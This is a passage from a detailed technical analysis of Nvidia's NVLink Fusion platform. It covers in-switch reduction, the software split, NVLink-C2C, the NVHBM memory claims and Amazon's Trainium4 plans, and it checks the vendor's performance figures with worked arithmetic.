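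The switches' arithmetic circuits are just fast enough to keep up with the links. Adding 72 sets of a billion 8-bit numbers takes 71 billion additions, and finishing them in 0.56 milliseconds requires about 128 trillion additions per second. Tom's Hardware gives 14.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second for an NVLink 6 switch tray, or 129.6 trillion for nine trays.

Nvidia's slides list the NVLink 5 rack at 130 TB/s for ordinary traffic and 260 TB/s for all-reduce. The links run at the same speed in both cases, but Nvidia doubles the all-reduce figure because each byte sent achieves what would otherwise take two bytes.

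Both times in the example exclude latency, the fixed delay of each step, which matters more when transfers are small. A model generating text may exchange only a megabyte at a time. A ring moves that much data in about 1 microsecond, but if each of its 142 steps adds a delay of 1 microsecond, the operation takes over 140 microseconds. An algorithm that uses the switches needs only two rounds of synchronization between accelerators. Real gains are smaller than this, partly because other software methods need fewer steps than a ring. Nvidia claims up to three times lower latency than a ring for one algorithm in which the switches copy data to all the GPUs at once.

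NVLink Fusion lets XPUs use in-switch addition, with two limits. The NVLink 5 switches add numbers of 8 to 32 bits, so an XPU that uses an unusual number format may have to convert its data first. The switches also can't halve traffic that needs no adding, such as the words a model sends to its experts, because each expert receives different data and all of it has to cross the network.

### The software, and what the customer has to write

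Nvidia supplies the software that runs the network, and the customer supplies the software that runs the XPU. The two interact in the compute tray's operating system and in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between accelerators.

When a rack starts up, a program on the switch trays called the fabric manager sets the routes through the switches. It can also divide the rack's accelerators into separate groups. In each compute tray, the customer's driver starts the XPU and uses Nvidia's bridge library to set up the chiplet. Nvidia's memory-management software then assigns the addresses that let one XPU read another's memory.

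A program that needs an all-reduce calls NCCL, which detects how the accelerators are connected, finds good paths for the data, and selects a method, such as a ring or addition in the switches. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), a conference presentation from ETH Zurich, describes the library as the de facto standard for communication between GPUs, but poorly documented. Nvidia divides the version for NVLink Fusion into a common core and an adapter for each kind of accelerator. For example, when the core schedules a transfer of data from one XPU to another, the adapter translates it into commands the XPU can execute.

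| Software | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and kernels | Turn a model into instructions for the XPU | Customer |
| NCCL core | Plans communication among accelerators | Nvidia |
| NCCL adapter for the XPU | Carries out the plan on the XPU | Nvidia has not specified |
| XPU driver | Starts and controls the XPU | Customer |
| Bridge library and chiplet firmware | Configure and run the NVLink connection | Nvidia |
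| Fabric manager | Sets routes through the switches | Nvidia |

The adapter could take substantial work to build. On Nvidia's GPUs, NCCL uses small GPU programs to copy and add data, and these need replacements on an XPU. Nvidia says NCCL has had ten years of tuning, but much of that was for GPUs, so the XPU version will need its own tuning.

The compiler and kernels are probably a larger job. A kernel is a short program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and a model runs fast only if its kernels suit the chip. The customer also has to connect the XPU to PyTorch or another framework for writing models, and provide tools for finding slow or faulty code.

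CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, does not remove this work. Compiled CUDA programs contain instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, so they do not run on an XPU, which has a different instruction set. A customer could write a compiler that translates CUDA source code, but Nvidia does not list one as part of NVLink Fusion. In connection with the program, Nvidia promises its CUDA-X libraries for systems that pair a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs, where the GPUs run the CUDA code.

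Nvidia also offers software for running many racks together. Mission Control manages and monitors the data center. Dynamo divides the work of answering users' requests among groups of accelerators, and NIXL moves data between those groups. These programs are useful mainly to operators with more than one kind of accelerator.

### What it means to mix XPUs and GPUs

Nvidia often describes NVLink Fusion as a way to combine XPUs with its GPUs. This can mean that they use the same rack design, work in the same data center, or share one NVLink network and read each other's memory. Only a shared network would let an XPU and a GPU exchange data at NVLink speed.

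Nvidia's MGX rack design can hold either GPUs or XPUs, so an operator can prepare space, power and cooling before deciding which racks will hold which. Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data-center business, told Nvidia that customers can start with racks of Nvidia GPUs and develop their XPU at a different pace. So far, only the GPU racks are in use. Amazon expects its first NVLink Fusion systems in production in the second half of 2027. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that the Korean chipmaker Rebellions would put its R200 processor in MGX racks, which it has not yet done.

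Nvidia also offers to combine racks of XPUs and racks of GPUs in one data center. One use is disaggregated inference, in which GPUs process a user's prompt and other accelerators generate the answer. The GPUs must send over the KV cache, the stored data for that conversation, but only once per request. A 10-gigabyte cache, for example, would take 50 milliseconds to send over a Vera Rubin GPU's 1.6-terabit-per-second scale-out connection, a delay few users would notice.

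Nvidia is already using this approach with chips from other designers. It sells racks of LPUs, inference chips based on technology it licensed from the startup Groq. Patel and colleagues explain that the LPUs exchange data with Nvidia's GPUs over Ethernet, even when both share the work on each layer of a model. They expect NVLink support only in a later LPU. In December 2026, Nvidia announced a similar plan to combine its GPUs with Cerebras chips through Dynamo. Different accelerators can therefore split a model without a common NVLink network, though neither project uses an NVLink Fusion XPU.

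The evidence for XPUs and GPUs in one NVLink network is much weaker. Astera Labs, an NVLink Fusion partner, says in *Why Connectivity is the New Frontier of AI Infrastructure* that NVLink Fusion connects other companies' XPUs to Nvidia's GPUs over NVLink, but it cites no demonstration. Nvidia's software diagram shows adapters for both GPUs and XPUs in the fabric manager. Having both would be useful in a mixed network, but just as useful if the same software ran on separate GPU and XPU racks.

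Nvidia's wording has become more cautious. In August 2026, Nvidia wrote on its product page that NVLink Fusion let "custom XPUs" integrate with GPUs. By November, it had changed this to "XPU systems" and "GPU rack-scale systems", which suggests combining whole racks of XPUs with whole racks of GPUs. The two arrangements Nvidia showed CRN in 2025 did not put XPUs and GPUs in the same network. Nvidia has not ruled out such a network, but a customer whose design depends on one would need a specific commitment from Nvidia.

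### Nvidia's comparison with Ethernet

Nvidia's claims of three times lower latency and ten times the packet rate of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" are hard to check because Nvidia does not specify the Ethernet equipment, the size of the messages or how busy the networks were, or say whether it measured or calculated the figures. The comparison also leaves out Ethernet equipment designed for scale-up networks, which many XPU designers would consider instead.

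The packet rate matters mainly for small messages. Suppose NVLink's packet rate is just high enough to fill a 1.8 TB/s link with packets that carry 64 bytes of data each, which takes 28 billion packets per second. A network with the same bandwidth but a tenth of the packet rate would deliver only 180 GB/s. With 4,096-byte packets, 440 million per second would fill either link, so NVLink's higher packet rate would make no difference. An XPU that reads individual values from other XPUs' memory would therefore benefit far more from the higher rate than one that copies large blocks.

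Lower latency matters more the faster the model has to answer. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer makes 120 exchanges for each word. If each exchange takes 3 microseconds over Ethernet and 1 microsecond over NVLink, Ethernet adds 240 microseconds per word. That is 2.4% of the time available for each word when a service produces 100 words per second for each user, but 24% at 1,000 words per second.

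## The links to the CPU and to memory

NVLink connects an XPU to the other accelerators in its rack. The XPU also needs a CPU to run the operating system and assign work, and HBM to hold the model. NVLink Fusion provides NVLink-C2C for the connection to the CPU and NVHBM for the memory. MediaTek has already built a chip with NVLink-C2C. NVHBM is newer, and all of its published performance figures come from Nvidia.

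### What NVLink-C2C carries

In most AI servers, the CPU and the accelerator have separate memories and exchange data over PCIe. After the CPU prepares data, software usually copies it into the accelerator's memory, waits for the copy to finish and then starts the accelerator. If the CPU needs the result, software copies it back.

With NVLink-C2C, the CPU and the accelerator can share one set of addresses. The CPU passes the accelerator an address, and the accelerator reads the data directly from the CPU's memory. The link is also coherent, which means that hardware keeps cached copies consistent, so the accelerator gets the newest value even if it is still in the CPU's cache. Without coherence, software has to empty the cache first, and mistakes in that step can cause hard-to-trace errors.

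In its 2025 slides, Nvidia promises that a custom CPU and an Nvidia GPU next to it can each access all the memory and perform atomic operations on it. Nvidia gives less detail for a custom XPU. It lists NVLink-C2C as the "optimal" option for connecting the XPU to a CPU, and its rack diagram shows PCIe as an alternative. A MediaTek customer could therefore connect its XPU to the NVLink network and keep an ordinary PCIe connection to the CPU.

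Shared memory is attractive mainly for its capacity. Nvidia's Vera CPU has up to 1.8 TB/s of NVLink-C2C bandwidth, but its memory delivers only 1.2 TB/s, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a version of HBM4E, the generation after today's HBM4, that reaches 4 TB/s from a single stack. Model weights, which the accelerator reads for every word it generates, therefore have to stay in HBM.

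The KV cache of an inactive conversation can move to the CPU's memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that operators already sort these caches by how often they need them, keeping active ones in HBM, less active ones in ordinary DRAM and rarely used ones on solid-state drives. When the user returns, the cache has to move back quickly. If Vera's 1.8 TB/s counts both directions, as Nvidia's NVLink figures do, an otherwise idle link could return a 10-gigabyte cache in about 11 milliseconds. A 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 connection, at 128 GB/s each way, would take about 78 milliseconds.

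#### The CPUs it can reach

Nvidia offers the link with Vera and the planned Rosa. The "other compatible processors" in the August announcement could include cloud companies' own CPUs. In November 2025, Nvidia and Arm added NVLink Fusion to Neoverse, the Arm platform on which many of those companies base their server CPUs. Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Hyperscale* lists AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta among the licensees. Wccftech's *NVIDIA & Arm Partner To Bring NVLink Fusion Support On Neoverse Platforms* reports that the link works with the chip-to-chip version of Arm's CHI protocol, so an Arm CPU that already uses CHI needs less new logic.

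Tim Wilson, an Intel vice president, has also endorsed the program for giving customers a choice of CPU. But a CPU can use NVLink-C2C only if its designers have put Nvidia's link circuits on the die, and adding them means waiting for a new chip.

#### Nvidia's claim of six times PCIe's efficiency

Nvidia claims that NVLink-C2C is up to 6 times as energy-efficient as PCIe Gen 6 and 3.5 times as area-efficient. The comparison covers only the PHY (the circuits that send and receive signals on the wires) and uses the PCIe PHY on Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia doesn't give the energy per bit for either link.

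On its product page, Nvidia gives the sixfold figure for "advanced packaging", which places dies very close together in one package. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA launches NVLink Fusion for custom AI factories* that Nvidia used the same figure in August 2026 for XPUs connected to CPUs, without that condition. But the CPUs and accelerators in Nvidia's compute trays are separate packages on a circuit board. Sending a signal across a board generally takes more energy than sending it within a package, so the advantage there may be smaller.

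At 1.8 TB/s, each picojoule per bit adds 14.4 watts. If PCIe used 6 picojoules per bit and NVLink-C2C used 1, the same traffic would take 86 watts over PCIe and 14 over NVLink-C2C. Each CPU serves two accelerators, so the saving would be 36 watts per accelerator, less than 2% of a 2,000-watt XPU's power. The practical benefit of NVLink-C2C is that it makes a CPU link this fast feasible. No designer would send that much traffic over PCIe, because it would need seven 16-lane connections.

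### GB10, where MediaTek already uses the link

MediaTek's experience with NVLink-C2C comes from the GB10, the processor in Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop computer. The GB10 has two dies in one package. MediaTek designed the die with the 20 Arm CPU cores and the memory controller, and Nvidia designed the GPU die. ServeTheHome credits MediaTek with most of the chip's development, although Nvidia sells it under its own name.

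Any memory access beyond the GPU's 24-megabyte cache has to cross NVLink-C2C to MediaTek's die, which controls the 128 gigabytes of shared memory, according to heise's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*. That memory has a 256-bit connection at 9.4 gigabits per second per wire, for a total of 301 GB/s. NVIDIA (2025) gives the link's total bandwidth as about 600 GB/s. If that total covers both directions, the link carries roughly 300 GB/s each way, which lets the GPU read at the full speed of the memory.

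The division of work matters more to an XPU customer than the speed. The NVLink Fusion chiplet arrives as a finished die, but NVLink-C2C is a circuit design that the customer has to build into its own silicon. For the GB10, Nvidia supplied this design to MediaTek, which built it into its die. The two companies then tested their hardware and software together on emulators, machines that imitate a chip before it exists. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that the first version of the silicon needed no redesign.

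MediaTek can clearly implement the link, but an XPU is a harder job. The GB10 is limited to 140 watts, uses no HBM, and has a link with a third of the bandwidth of Vera's. Its accelerator was also Nvidia's own GPU, which already had the logic for coherence. Someone would have to write and test equivalent logic for a customer's XPU.

### How NVHBM moves the memory controller

In ordinary HBM, the memory controller is on the XPU, along with a PHY for the wires to the stack. JEDEC, the standards body for memory, defines the connection between the XPU and the base die, so an XPU can use stacks from different makers. A read from ordinary HBM works like this:

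1. A compute element on the XPU requests the data at some address.
2. The memory controller, also on the XPU, works out where in the stack the data are. It arranges the waiting requests in an efficient order and issues detailed DRAM commands, including the regular refreshes that keep DRAM from losing its contents.
3. The XPU's PHY sends the commands to the base die. In HBM4, the data bus between them has 2,048 wires in 32 channels.
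4. The base die passes the commands up the stack, and the data return over the bus.

With NVHBM, the second step happens in the base die. The XPU sends a plain request to read or write an address, and Nvidia's controller underneath the DRAM turns it into commands. Because the XPU no longer manages the DRAM, the connection between the dies doesn't have to be a JEDEC memory bus, and Nvidia uses its own narrower, faster link instead.

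A narrower link frees area because every wire needs its own driver, receiver and solder bump on the XPU. HBM4's wires are slow compared with other links between dies, so the bus uses many of them. At the standard's top speed of 8 gigabits per second per wire, 2,048 wires carry about 2 TB/s. SK hynix has doubled the speed per wire to 16 gigabits per second in its HBM4E samples. At 48 gigabits per second, which UCIe 3.0 allows, about 683 wires could carry as much data to the XPU as 2,048 wires at the HBM4E speed. The real number would be higher, since HBM's data wires handle reads and writes in turn, while a serial link normally has separate wires for each direction.

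Nvidia says the new PHY and the move of the controller together reduce "PHY and support area" on the XPU by up to 67%. Its posts don't give the link's width or speed. Counterpoint Research considers the 67% the only Nvidia figure that follows from something outsiders can check, the number of pins.

The move puts a busy controller directly beneath the DRAM, which tolerates heat poorly. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are already the leading cause of GPU failures in data centers. NVHBM may well run cool enough, particularly if it uses less power overall, but Nvidia has not discussed the added heat or published any temperatures or failure rates.

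#### Who designs it and who makes it

Nvidia designs the base die, including the controller and the link, and memory makers build the stacks to that design. Nvidia says several "leading" makers will offer the stacks but has not named any. Counterpoint Research expects all three large makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, to take part.

A memory maker may have another company make the base die. TrendForce reports that SK hynix and Micron are using TSMC for their HBM4E base dies, and that SK hynix plans to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process for its premium designs. An NVHBM stack could therefore combine an Nvidia design, TSMC logic and SK hynix memory.

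Base dies from different makers normally have different internal designs, so a company that buys from two makers has to test its XPU with both. Nvidia says a single NVHBM design reduces that work. It also plans to use the same technology in its future GPUs.

### Nvidia's comparison with HBM4E

Nvidia compares NVHBM with standard HBM4E, which memory makers have shipped as samples but not, as far as they have announced, in volume. Samsung shipped its first samples on May 29, 2026, and SK hynix followed on June 18. An industry official said at the time that neither company had announced customer qualification or volume production, according to ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026). In July, Chen (2026) reported progress in Samsung's internal tests in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*. TechRadar expects volume shipments in 2027, according to its article *Nvidia unveils custom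 high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*.

Even HBM4, the previous generation, is recent. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* that SK hynix began volume shipments of HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of June. Sean (2026) writes in *HBM3E vs HBM4* that in October SK hynix still expected HBM4 to overtake the older HBM3E only in the fourth quarter.

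#### Bandwidth

Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than "standard HBM4E", but HBM4E does not yet have a single speed, and Nvidia has not said which speed it used for the comparison. *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, gives 14 gigabits per second per wire for Samsung's samples and 16 for SK hynix's. With 2,048 wires per stack, that is 3.6 and 4.1 TB/s. A 30% gain would raise these to about 4.7 and 5.3 TB/s, and the lower of those is only 14% more than SK hynix's samples already deliver.

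A faster link helps only if the DRAM dies can supply data fast enough to use it. Nvidia does not explain whether the extra bandwidth comes from faster DRAM, better scheduling in its controller, or both.

#### Area

Nvidia says in one part of its technical post that NVHBM allows up to 25% more compute area, and in another that it frees up to 30% more silicon "for compute or other features". The 67% cut could account for either figure only if the memory interface was very large to begin with.

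If the die has a fixed size and holds only compute circuits and the memory interface, the compute area can grow by 25% only if the 67% of the interface area that NVHBM removes equals a quarter of the original compute area. The original interface would then be 0.25 / 0.67 = 0.37 times the size of the compute area, or about 27% of the die. For the 30% figure, the interface would have to be about 31% of the die.

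An XPU with fewer stacks would gain less. If its interface took up 15% of the die, the same 67% cut would enlarge the compute area by 12%. Nvidia also mentions "up to 80% more usable silicon across the entire layout", but doesn't define the layout or explain how it measured the gain.

Marvell announced the same basic idea in December 2024 and also claimed up to 25% more compute area. That makes Nvidia's figure more believable, although Marvell was also describing its own product.

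#### Power

According to Nvidia, NVHBM uses up to 15% less power than HBM4E, which could make room for 15,000 more XPUs in a one-gigawatt data center with 2,000-watt XPUs. If the XPUs take all the power, one gigawatt can run 500,000 of them. Another 15,000 need 30 megawatts, so each of the original 500,000 has to save 60 watts. If that saving is 15% of the HBM's power, the HBM in each XPU uses about 400 watts.

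That amount is plausible for a large accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight HBM stacks, and in an XPU with the same number, 400 watts would be 50 watts per stack. But 15,000 more XPUs is only a 3% increase, and a data center also has to power CPUs, switches and cooling. If 70% of the gigawatt reached the XPUs, the saving would make room for about 10,500 more.

The bandwidth and power gains may not be available together. Nvidia doesn't specify whether NVHBM uses 15% less power than HBM4E at the same bandwidth or while delivering 30% more. If the 15% figure is for the same bandwidth, and power rises in proportion to traffic, using all the extra bandwidth would take 0.85 × 1.3 ≈ 1.1 times as much power as HBM4E, leaving no savings to power more XPUs. It is also unclear whether Nvidia's "HBM power" includes the controller, which counts toward the XPU's power in an ordinary design.

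#### Overall speed

Nvidia says these gains together produce a "30% overall end-to-end performance increase per XPU". A 30% increase in memory bandwidth would achieve that by itself only if memory bandwidth were the sole limit on speed. If it limits a 100-second job for only 50 seconds, the increase shortens those 50 seconds to 38.5. The whole job then takes 88.5 seconds, which is a 13% increase in speed.

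The larger compute area can make up much of the difference. The last column of the table shows the result if 25% more area makes the remaining work 25% faster.

| Share of running time that memory limits | Speed gain from 30% more bandwidth | Speed gain with 25% more compute as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 75% | 21% | 29% |
| 50% | 13% | 27% |
| 25% | 6% | 26% |

Nvidia's 30% is therefore a reasonable upper limit, but the last column is generous because the extra compute circuits need power. If HBM uses 400 of an XPU's 2,000 watts and compute uses most of the other 1,600, 25% more compute at the same clock speed needs up to 400 more watts, while NVHBM saves about 60. The designer would have to slow the chip down or raise its power limit, and the operator couldn't also use the saved 60 watts to run additional XPUs.

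Generating text is the most promising use of faster memory, because the accelerator rereads the weights and the KV cache for every word. Patel and colleagues find that memory bandwidth limits most of this work, while compute more often limits training. Even in text generation, faster memory does not reduce the time an XPU spends waiting for other XPUs.

### The objections to NVHBM

Companies can get NVHBM only through NVLink Fusion, so they can't combine it with another scale-up network. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* reports that Nvidia offers it only to its custom-chip partners and that it does not replace ordinary HBM. NVLink Fusion should also work with ordinary HBM, since Nvidia's slides from 2025, a year before NVHBM existed, show the NVLink chiplet beside an XPU that uses it. MediaTek and Nvidia say that customers can adjust the memory to their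 workload, but they don't say whether that includes choosing ordinary HBM.

Few companies have committed to NVHBM, and as of November 2026, Nvidia still named only Amazon's Annapurna Labs as a user on its product page. TechRadar notes that Amazon has not said which chip will have NVHBM, and that Nvidia has not said which of its GPU generations will have it first.

Analysts' main concern is control of the base die. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) describes NVHBM as a managed form of existing custom HBM, and as a way for Nvidia to extend its control from GPUs to the memory of other companies' chips. Counterpoint Research argues that the base die is where accelerator designers can now differentiate their products. A company with its own base die could add special functions or tune the controller to the way its models read memory, whereas NVHBM gives every customer the same base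 die.

Customers can still choose custom HBM instead. Marvell offers its own version, SK hynix is developing one, and Samsung expects to send customers its first samples in 2027. Custom HBM gives the customer more control over the base die but leaves it with more of the design and testing, work that NVHBM is meant to remove.

Good HBM stacks are scarce, and Sean expects buyers without long-term contracts to wait for them. A common design helps because a customer can turn to a second memory maker if the first runs short. But Nvidia plans to use the same technology in its own GPUs, and Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to remain the largest buyer of HBM in 2027. XPU customers might then compete with Nvidia for the same stacks. Neither Nvidia nor MediaTek has explained who would get them first.

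A customer also has to decide early, because the choice of memory affects the design of the compute die. An XPU designed for NVHBM has no memory controller or JEDEC interface, so it can't switch to standard HBM if NVHBM is late or disappointing. Its designers would have to add both, which means a new version of the die and less room for compute. Including interfaces for both kinds of memory from the start would avoid the redesign, but it would use up the area NVHBM is supposed to free.

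## The work a customer is spared, and the evidence from earlier adopters

NVLink Fusion's chiplet, memory, switches and rack replace parts that an accelerator project would otherwise have to design, buy and test. The benefit to a customer depends on which of those jobs it would have done itself and whether they were delaying the project. Amazon announced its plans for NVLink Fusion in December 2025, so its project provides the longest record for checking Nvidia's promise of faster development.

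### From architecture to installed rack

The customer's architects first decide which calculations the XPU must do quickly and in which number formats, and how much memory and network bandwidth the compute circuits need to stay busy. Engineers then write the logic and check it in simulation. The customer still does all of this work under NVLink Fusion.

The next part of the design is the edges of the die, where the XPU needs links to the other dies in its package, SerDes for the scale-up network, a memory interface and a connection to a CPU. These circuits are partly analog, so their behavior depends on the manufacturing process, and engineers have to redo much of the work when they move to a new process.

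The package has to keep the dies flat as they heat and cool, and deliver their power. At 0.8 volts, for example, a 2,000-watt XPU draws 2,500 amperes.

Outside the chip package, someone has to design the trays, cooling, power supply, switches and rack, and connect storage and security. NVIDIA says teams developing XPUs often underestimate this work. A rack needs even ordinary parts such as busbars and hose couplings. NVIDIA counts hundreds of thousands of components and dozens of suppliers, and one late part can delay the whole system.

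Nvidia and MediaTek have not published a full division of this work. The table shows a division inferred from what each company supplies, for a customer that takes the whole platform. "Design partner" means a firm such as MediaTek or Broadcom.

| Step | Without NVLink Fusion | With NVLink Fusion through MediaTek |
|---|---|---|
| Compute architecture and logic | Customer | Customer |
| Physical layout of the compute die | Customer or design partner | MediaTek |
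| Die-to-die link to the network | Customer or design partner, if the design needs one | MediaTek on the XPU, Nvidia on the chiplet |
| SerDes for the scale-up network | Design partner or a supplier of circuit blocks | Nvidia, in the chiplet |
| CPU link | Design partner, usually with PCIe | Nvidia's circuit design, which MediaTek builds into the XPU |
| Memory controller | Customer or design partner | Nvidia, in the NVHBM base die |
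| Memory stacks | Memory maker | Memory maker, to Nvidia's base-die design |
| Manufacture of the compute die | Foundry | Foundry |
| Packaging | Design partner plans it; foundry or packaging firm assembles it | MediaTek plans it; foundry or packaging firm assembles it |
| Compute trays | Customer and a server maker | Server maker, starting from Nvidia's reference design |
| Rack, power and cooling | Customer and its suppliers | Nvidia's MGX design; MGX suppliers make the parts |
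| Scale-up switches | Customer or a switch supplier | Nvidia |
| Network software | Customer or a switch supplier | Nvidia, except possibly the adapter for the XPU |
| Compiler, kernels and driver | Customer | Customer |
| Qualification | Customer and design partner, for nearly everything | Nvidia and MediaTek for the standard parts; customer and MediaTek for the compute die and finished package |

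A company that already planned to hire MediaTek would save less of its own work inside the package than Nvidia suggests. In a full custom design, MediaTek would supply the SerDes, memory interface and die-to-die links anyway. With NVLink Fusion, Nvidia takes over much of that work, so the main change for the customer is that it pays for Nvidia's circuits instead of MediaTek's.

The customer is probably spared more work outside the package. Design partners have usually done less there, and the customer would have needed its own engineers for the rack, the network and the software that runs it.

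MediaTek also still has to coordinate suppliers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA MediaTek Partnership Deepens With $3.5 Billion Investment* lists packaging, physical implementation and the supply chain as MediaTek's responsibilities. Compute dies from the foundry, chiplets from Nvidia and memory stacks from a memory maker must all reach the packaging line together, because a package missing any of them can't ship.

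### What engineers can test before the customer's chip exists

"Prebuilt, prequalified and system-prevalidated" should mean that the platform's parts exist, last and work together in a rack. Engineers can test much of this with substitutes for the missing XPU:

- **Cooling and power:** Electric heaters the size of an XPU can show whether the cold plates and coolant remove enough heat.
- **Packaging:** Dummy dies with wiring but no working logic can go through hundreds of cycles of heating and cooling, which reveal warping and cracked joints.
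- **The UCIe link:** A small test chip with the same UCIe block, made on the same process as the future XPU, can exchange data with the real chiplet.
- **Switches, cables and network software:** Nvidia's GPUs already use these in the NVL72, so years of faults and repairs with GPUs count as evidence.
- **The building:** NVIDIA offers a digital model of a gigawatt-scale data center in which operators can check power and cooling before construction.

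None of these tests covers the customer's own logic, whichever ones the companies ran. Engineers can run that logic on an emulator, but emulators are slow. If the emulator runs at 1 megahertz and the finished chip at 2 gigahertz, a full day of emulation covers 43 seconds of real operation. A fault that appears once an hour under heavy traffic would probably go unnoticed until the finished chip arrived.

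Heaters and dummy dies also can't reproduce how a real XPU uses power. A rack of 72 XPUs at 2,000 watts each draws 144 kilowatts. If they all pause to exchange data and then resume together, demand on the power supply drops and jumps back within moments. The size of the jump depends on the XPU and the model it is running. Hot spots on the compute die depend on the die's layout.

The more a customer changes the design that the companies tested, the less useful the early test results become. A customer that accepts a standard package layout could rely on most of them. If a customer needs a larger package or a different number of memory stacks, MediaTek would have to repeat much of the packaging work.

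### How much time a ready-made rack can save

Nvidia says that developing the network, rack and software for a custom chip can take years and cost billions of dollars, but it does not say how much of that time and expense an adopter avoids. In its announcements for Amazon, d-Matrix and MediaTek, Nvidia promises a shorter time to market but does not give a figure in months or dollars.

A customer is likely to save less calendar time than work, because teams develop the chip and the rack in parallel. Suppose the chip takes 36 months from first architecture to production. The rack and network take 30 months, but that team can't start until month 12, when it knows the chip's power and bandwidth. The rack is then ready at month 42, six months after the chip. If Nvidia's parts cut the rack work to 12 months, the rack is ready at month 24, and production can start when the chip is ready at month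 36. The customer avoids 18 months of work but reaches production only six months sooner. If its own rack would have been ready by month 36, it saves the cost of the work but no calendar time.

Proven parts also make a schedule more reliable. Suppose a project depends on five new parts, each with an 80% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. The chance that all five arrive on time is 33%. If three of the five already exist and work, it rises to 64%.

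Operators already use the NVL72's rack and switches with GPUs, but the chiplet and NVHBM are much newer. A customer that adopts these newer parts trades the risk of a delay in its own design for the risk of a delay in Nvidia's.

Customers can also save on production lines. Jack Luoh of the server maker Quanta told NVIDIA that his company is close to fully automating assembly of the Vera Rubin NVL72, and that XPUs with NVLink Fusion could use most of the same investment. A rack of the customer's own design would need new tooling, tests, and worker training.

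Being able to start with GPU racks and add XPUs later is valuable even if the XPU arrives no sooner. A building designed around one unfinished XPU may sit empty if the chip is late, but filling it with GPUs lets it earn money in the meantime. For a company spending billions on a site, this protection against delay could be worth more than shortening the design schedule by a few months.

The customer still has to match its schedule to Nvidia's. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its racks, so an XPU that is a year late could arrive when Nvidia's suppliers are moving to the next generation. Nvidia and MediaTek have not said how long they will keep supplying an older chiplet or switch.

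### Amazon's Trainium4

Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs the Trainium accelerators that AWS rents out alongside Nvidia's GPUs. In December 2025, Amazon announced that it was designing the fourth generation, Trainium4, to support NVLink Fusion. Nvidia added that Trainium4 would work with sixth-generation NVLink and MGX racks, as the first of several generations.

Amazon planned to keep its own Graviton CPUs, its Elastic Fabric Adapter scale-out network, and its Nitro system for security and virtualization. It would therefore take the scale-up network and rack design from Nvidia and supply most of the rest itself.

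Amazon already knew how to build a scale-up network. Its Trainium3 systems use Amazon's own switches to connect up to 144 chips, twice as many accelerators as an NVL72. Amazon said it chose NVLink Fusion mainly so that one rack design could hold both GPU and Trainium servers at a lower cost. According to Nvidia, AWS had already installed large numbers of MGX racks for Nvidia's GPUs.

The case for a common rack has become stronger since then. In August 2026, Amazon said it would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. That would fill nearly 28,000 racks if each held 72 GPUs. Trainium servers that fit the same racks could share their suppliers, spare parts and cooling.

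CC Lee, a hardware manager at Annapurna, also cited time to market and access to several suppliers. Lee made these comments in a promotional article by Nvidia, before Annapurna had a finished system to judge by.

#### Schedule and status

Trainium4's published schedule has been steady. In April 2026, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy wrote that the chip was about 18 months from broad availability, or around October 2027. Customers had already reserved a significant part of the supply. On December 1, 2026, AWS head Matt Garman said that Trainium4 UltraServers, Amazon's large multi-chip systems, would start to reach production in the second half of 2027, Haranas reports.

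These dates do not show that NVLink Fusion gets a chip released sooner. Amazon made Trainium2 generally available in December 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025, both using Amazon's own network. Trainium4 will follow 19 to 24 months after Trainium3, but it is also a more ambitious chip, so the longer gap may have nothing to do with NVLink. Amazon first promised at least six times Trainium3's computing speed in a 4-bit number format and four times its memory bandwidth. It now promises ten times the speed and five times the bandwidth.

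Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium4 has already exceeded its performance goals. Garman spoke of the performance AWS was "seeing", which could refer to early chips or to simulations.

Part of the improvement came from AI. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) describes how AWS had AI agents run hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use. The agents finished in under a week what used to take months, and made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient. This sped up the design of the compute die, which NVLink Fusion leaves to the customer. If AI agents shorten chip design generally, a slow rack project is more likely to delay the whole system, which makes a ready-made rack more useful. But agents might also shorten rack design, which would make a ready-made rack less useful.

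#### Whether Trainium4 will use NVLink from the start

Amazon's latest description of Trainium4 makes it a weaker precedent for MediaTek's customers. According to 智东西, AWS said on December 3, 2026 that the chip would have twice Trainium3's bandwidth over NeuronLink, Amazon's link between Trainium chips. AWS also described a scale-up network of up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips, 16 times as many as an NVLink 6 rack connects. Nvidia's system of that size is not due until 2028. The network AWS described is therefore probably Amazon's own. Haranas's account of Garman's remarks on Trainium4 two days earlier does not mention NVLink either.

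In August, Amazon repeated that its next-generation Trainium chips would support NVLink Fusion. Amazon may be preparing two kinds of Trainium4 system, one with NVLink and one with NeuronLink, or it may be using the NeuronLink name for both networks. The date in the second half of 2027 is for Trainium4 in general, and the first systems may not use NVLink.

NVHBM seems more likely to appear in a later chip than in Trainium4. Amazon said only that Annapurna would work with the technology, and AWS told Nvidia that it looked forward to the benefits for "future AWS infrastructure designs". XPU designers have to choose NVHBM early, and Nvidia announced it only about a year before Trainium4's production date.

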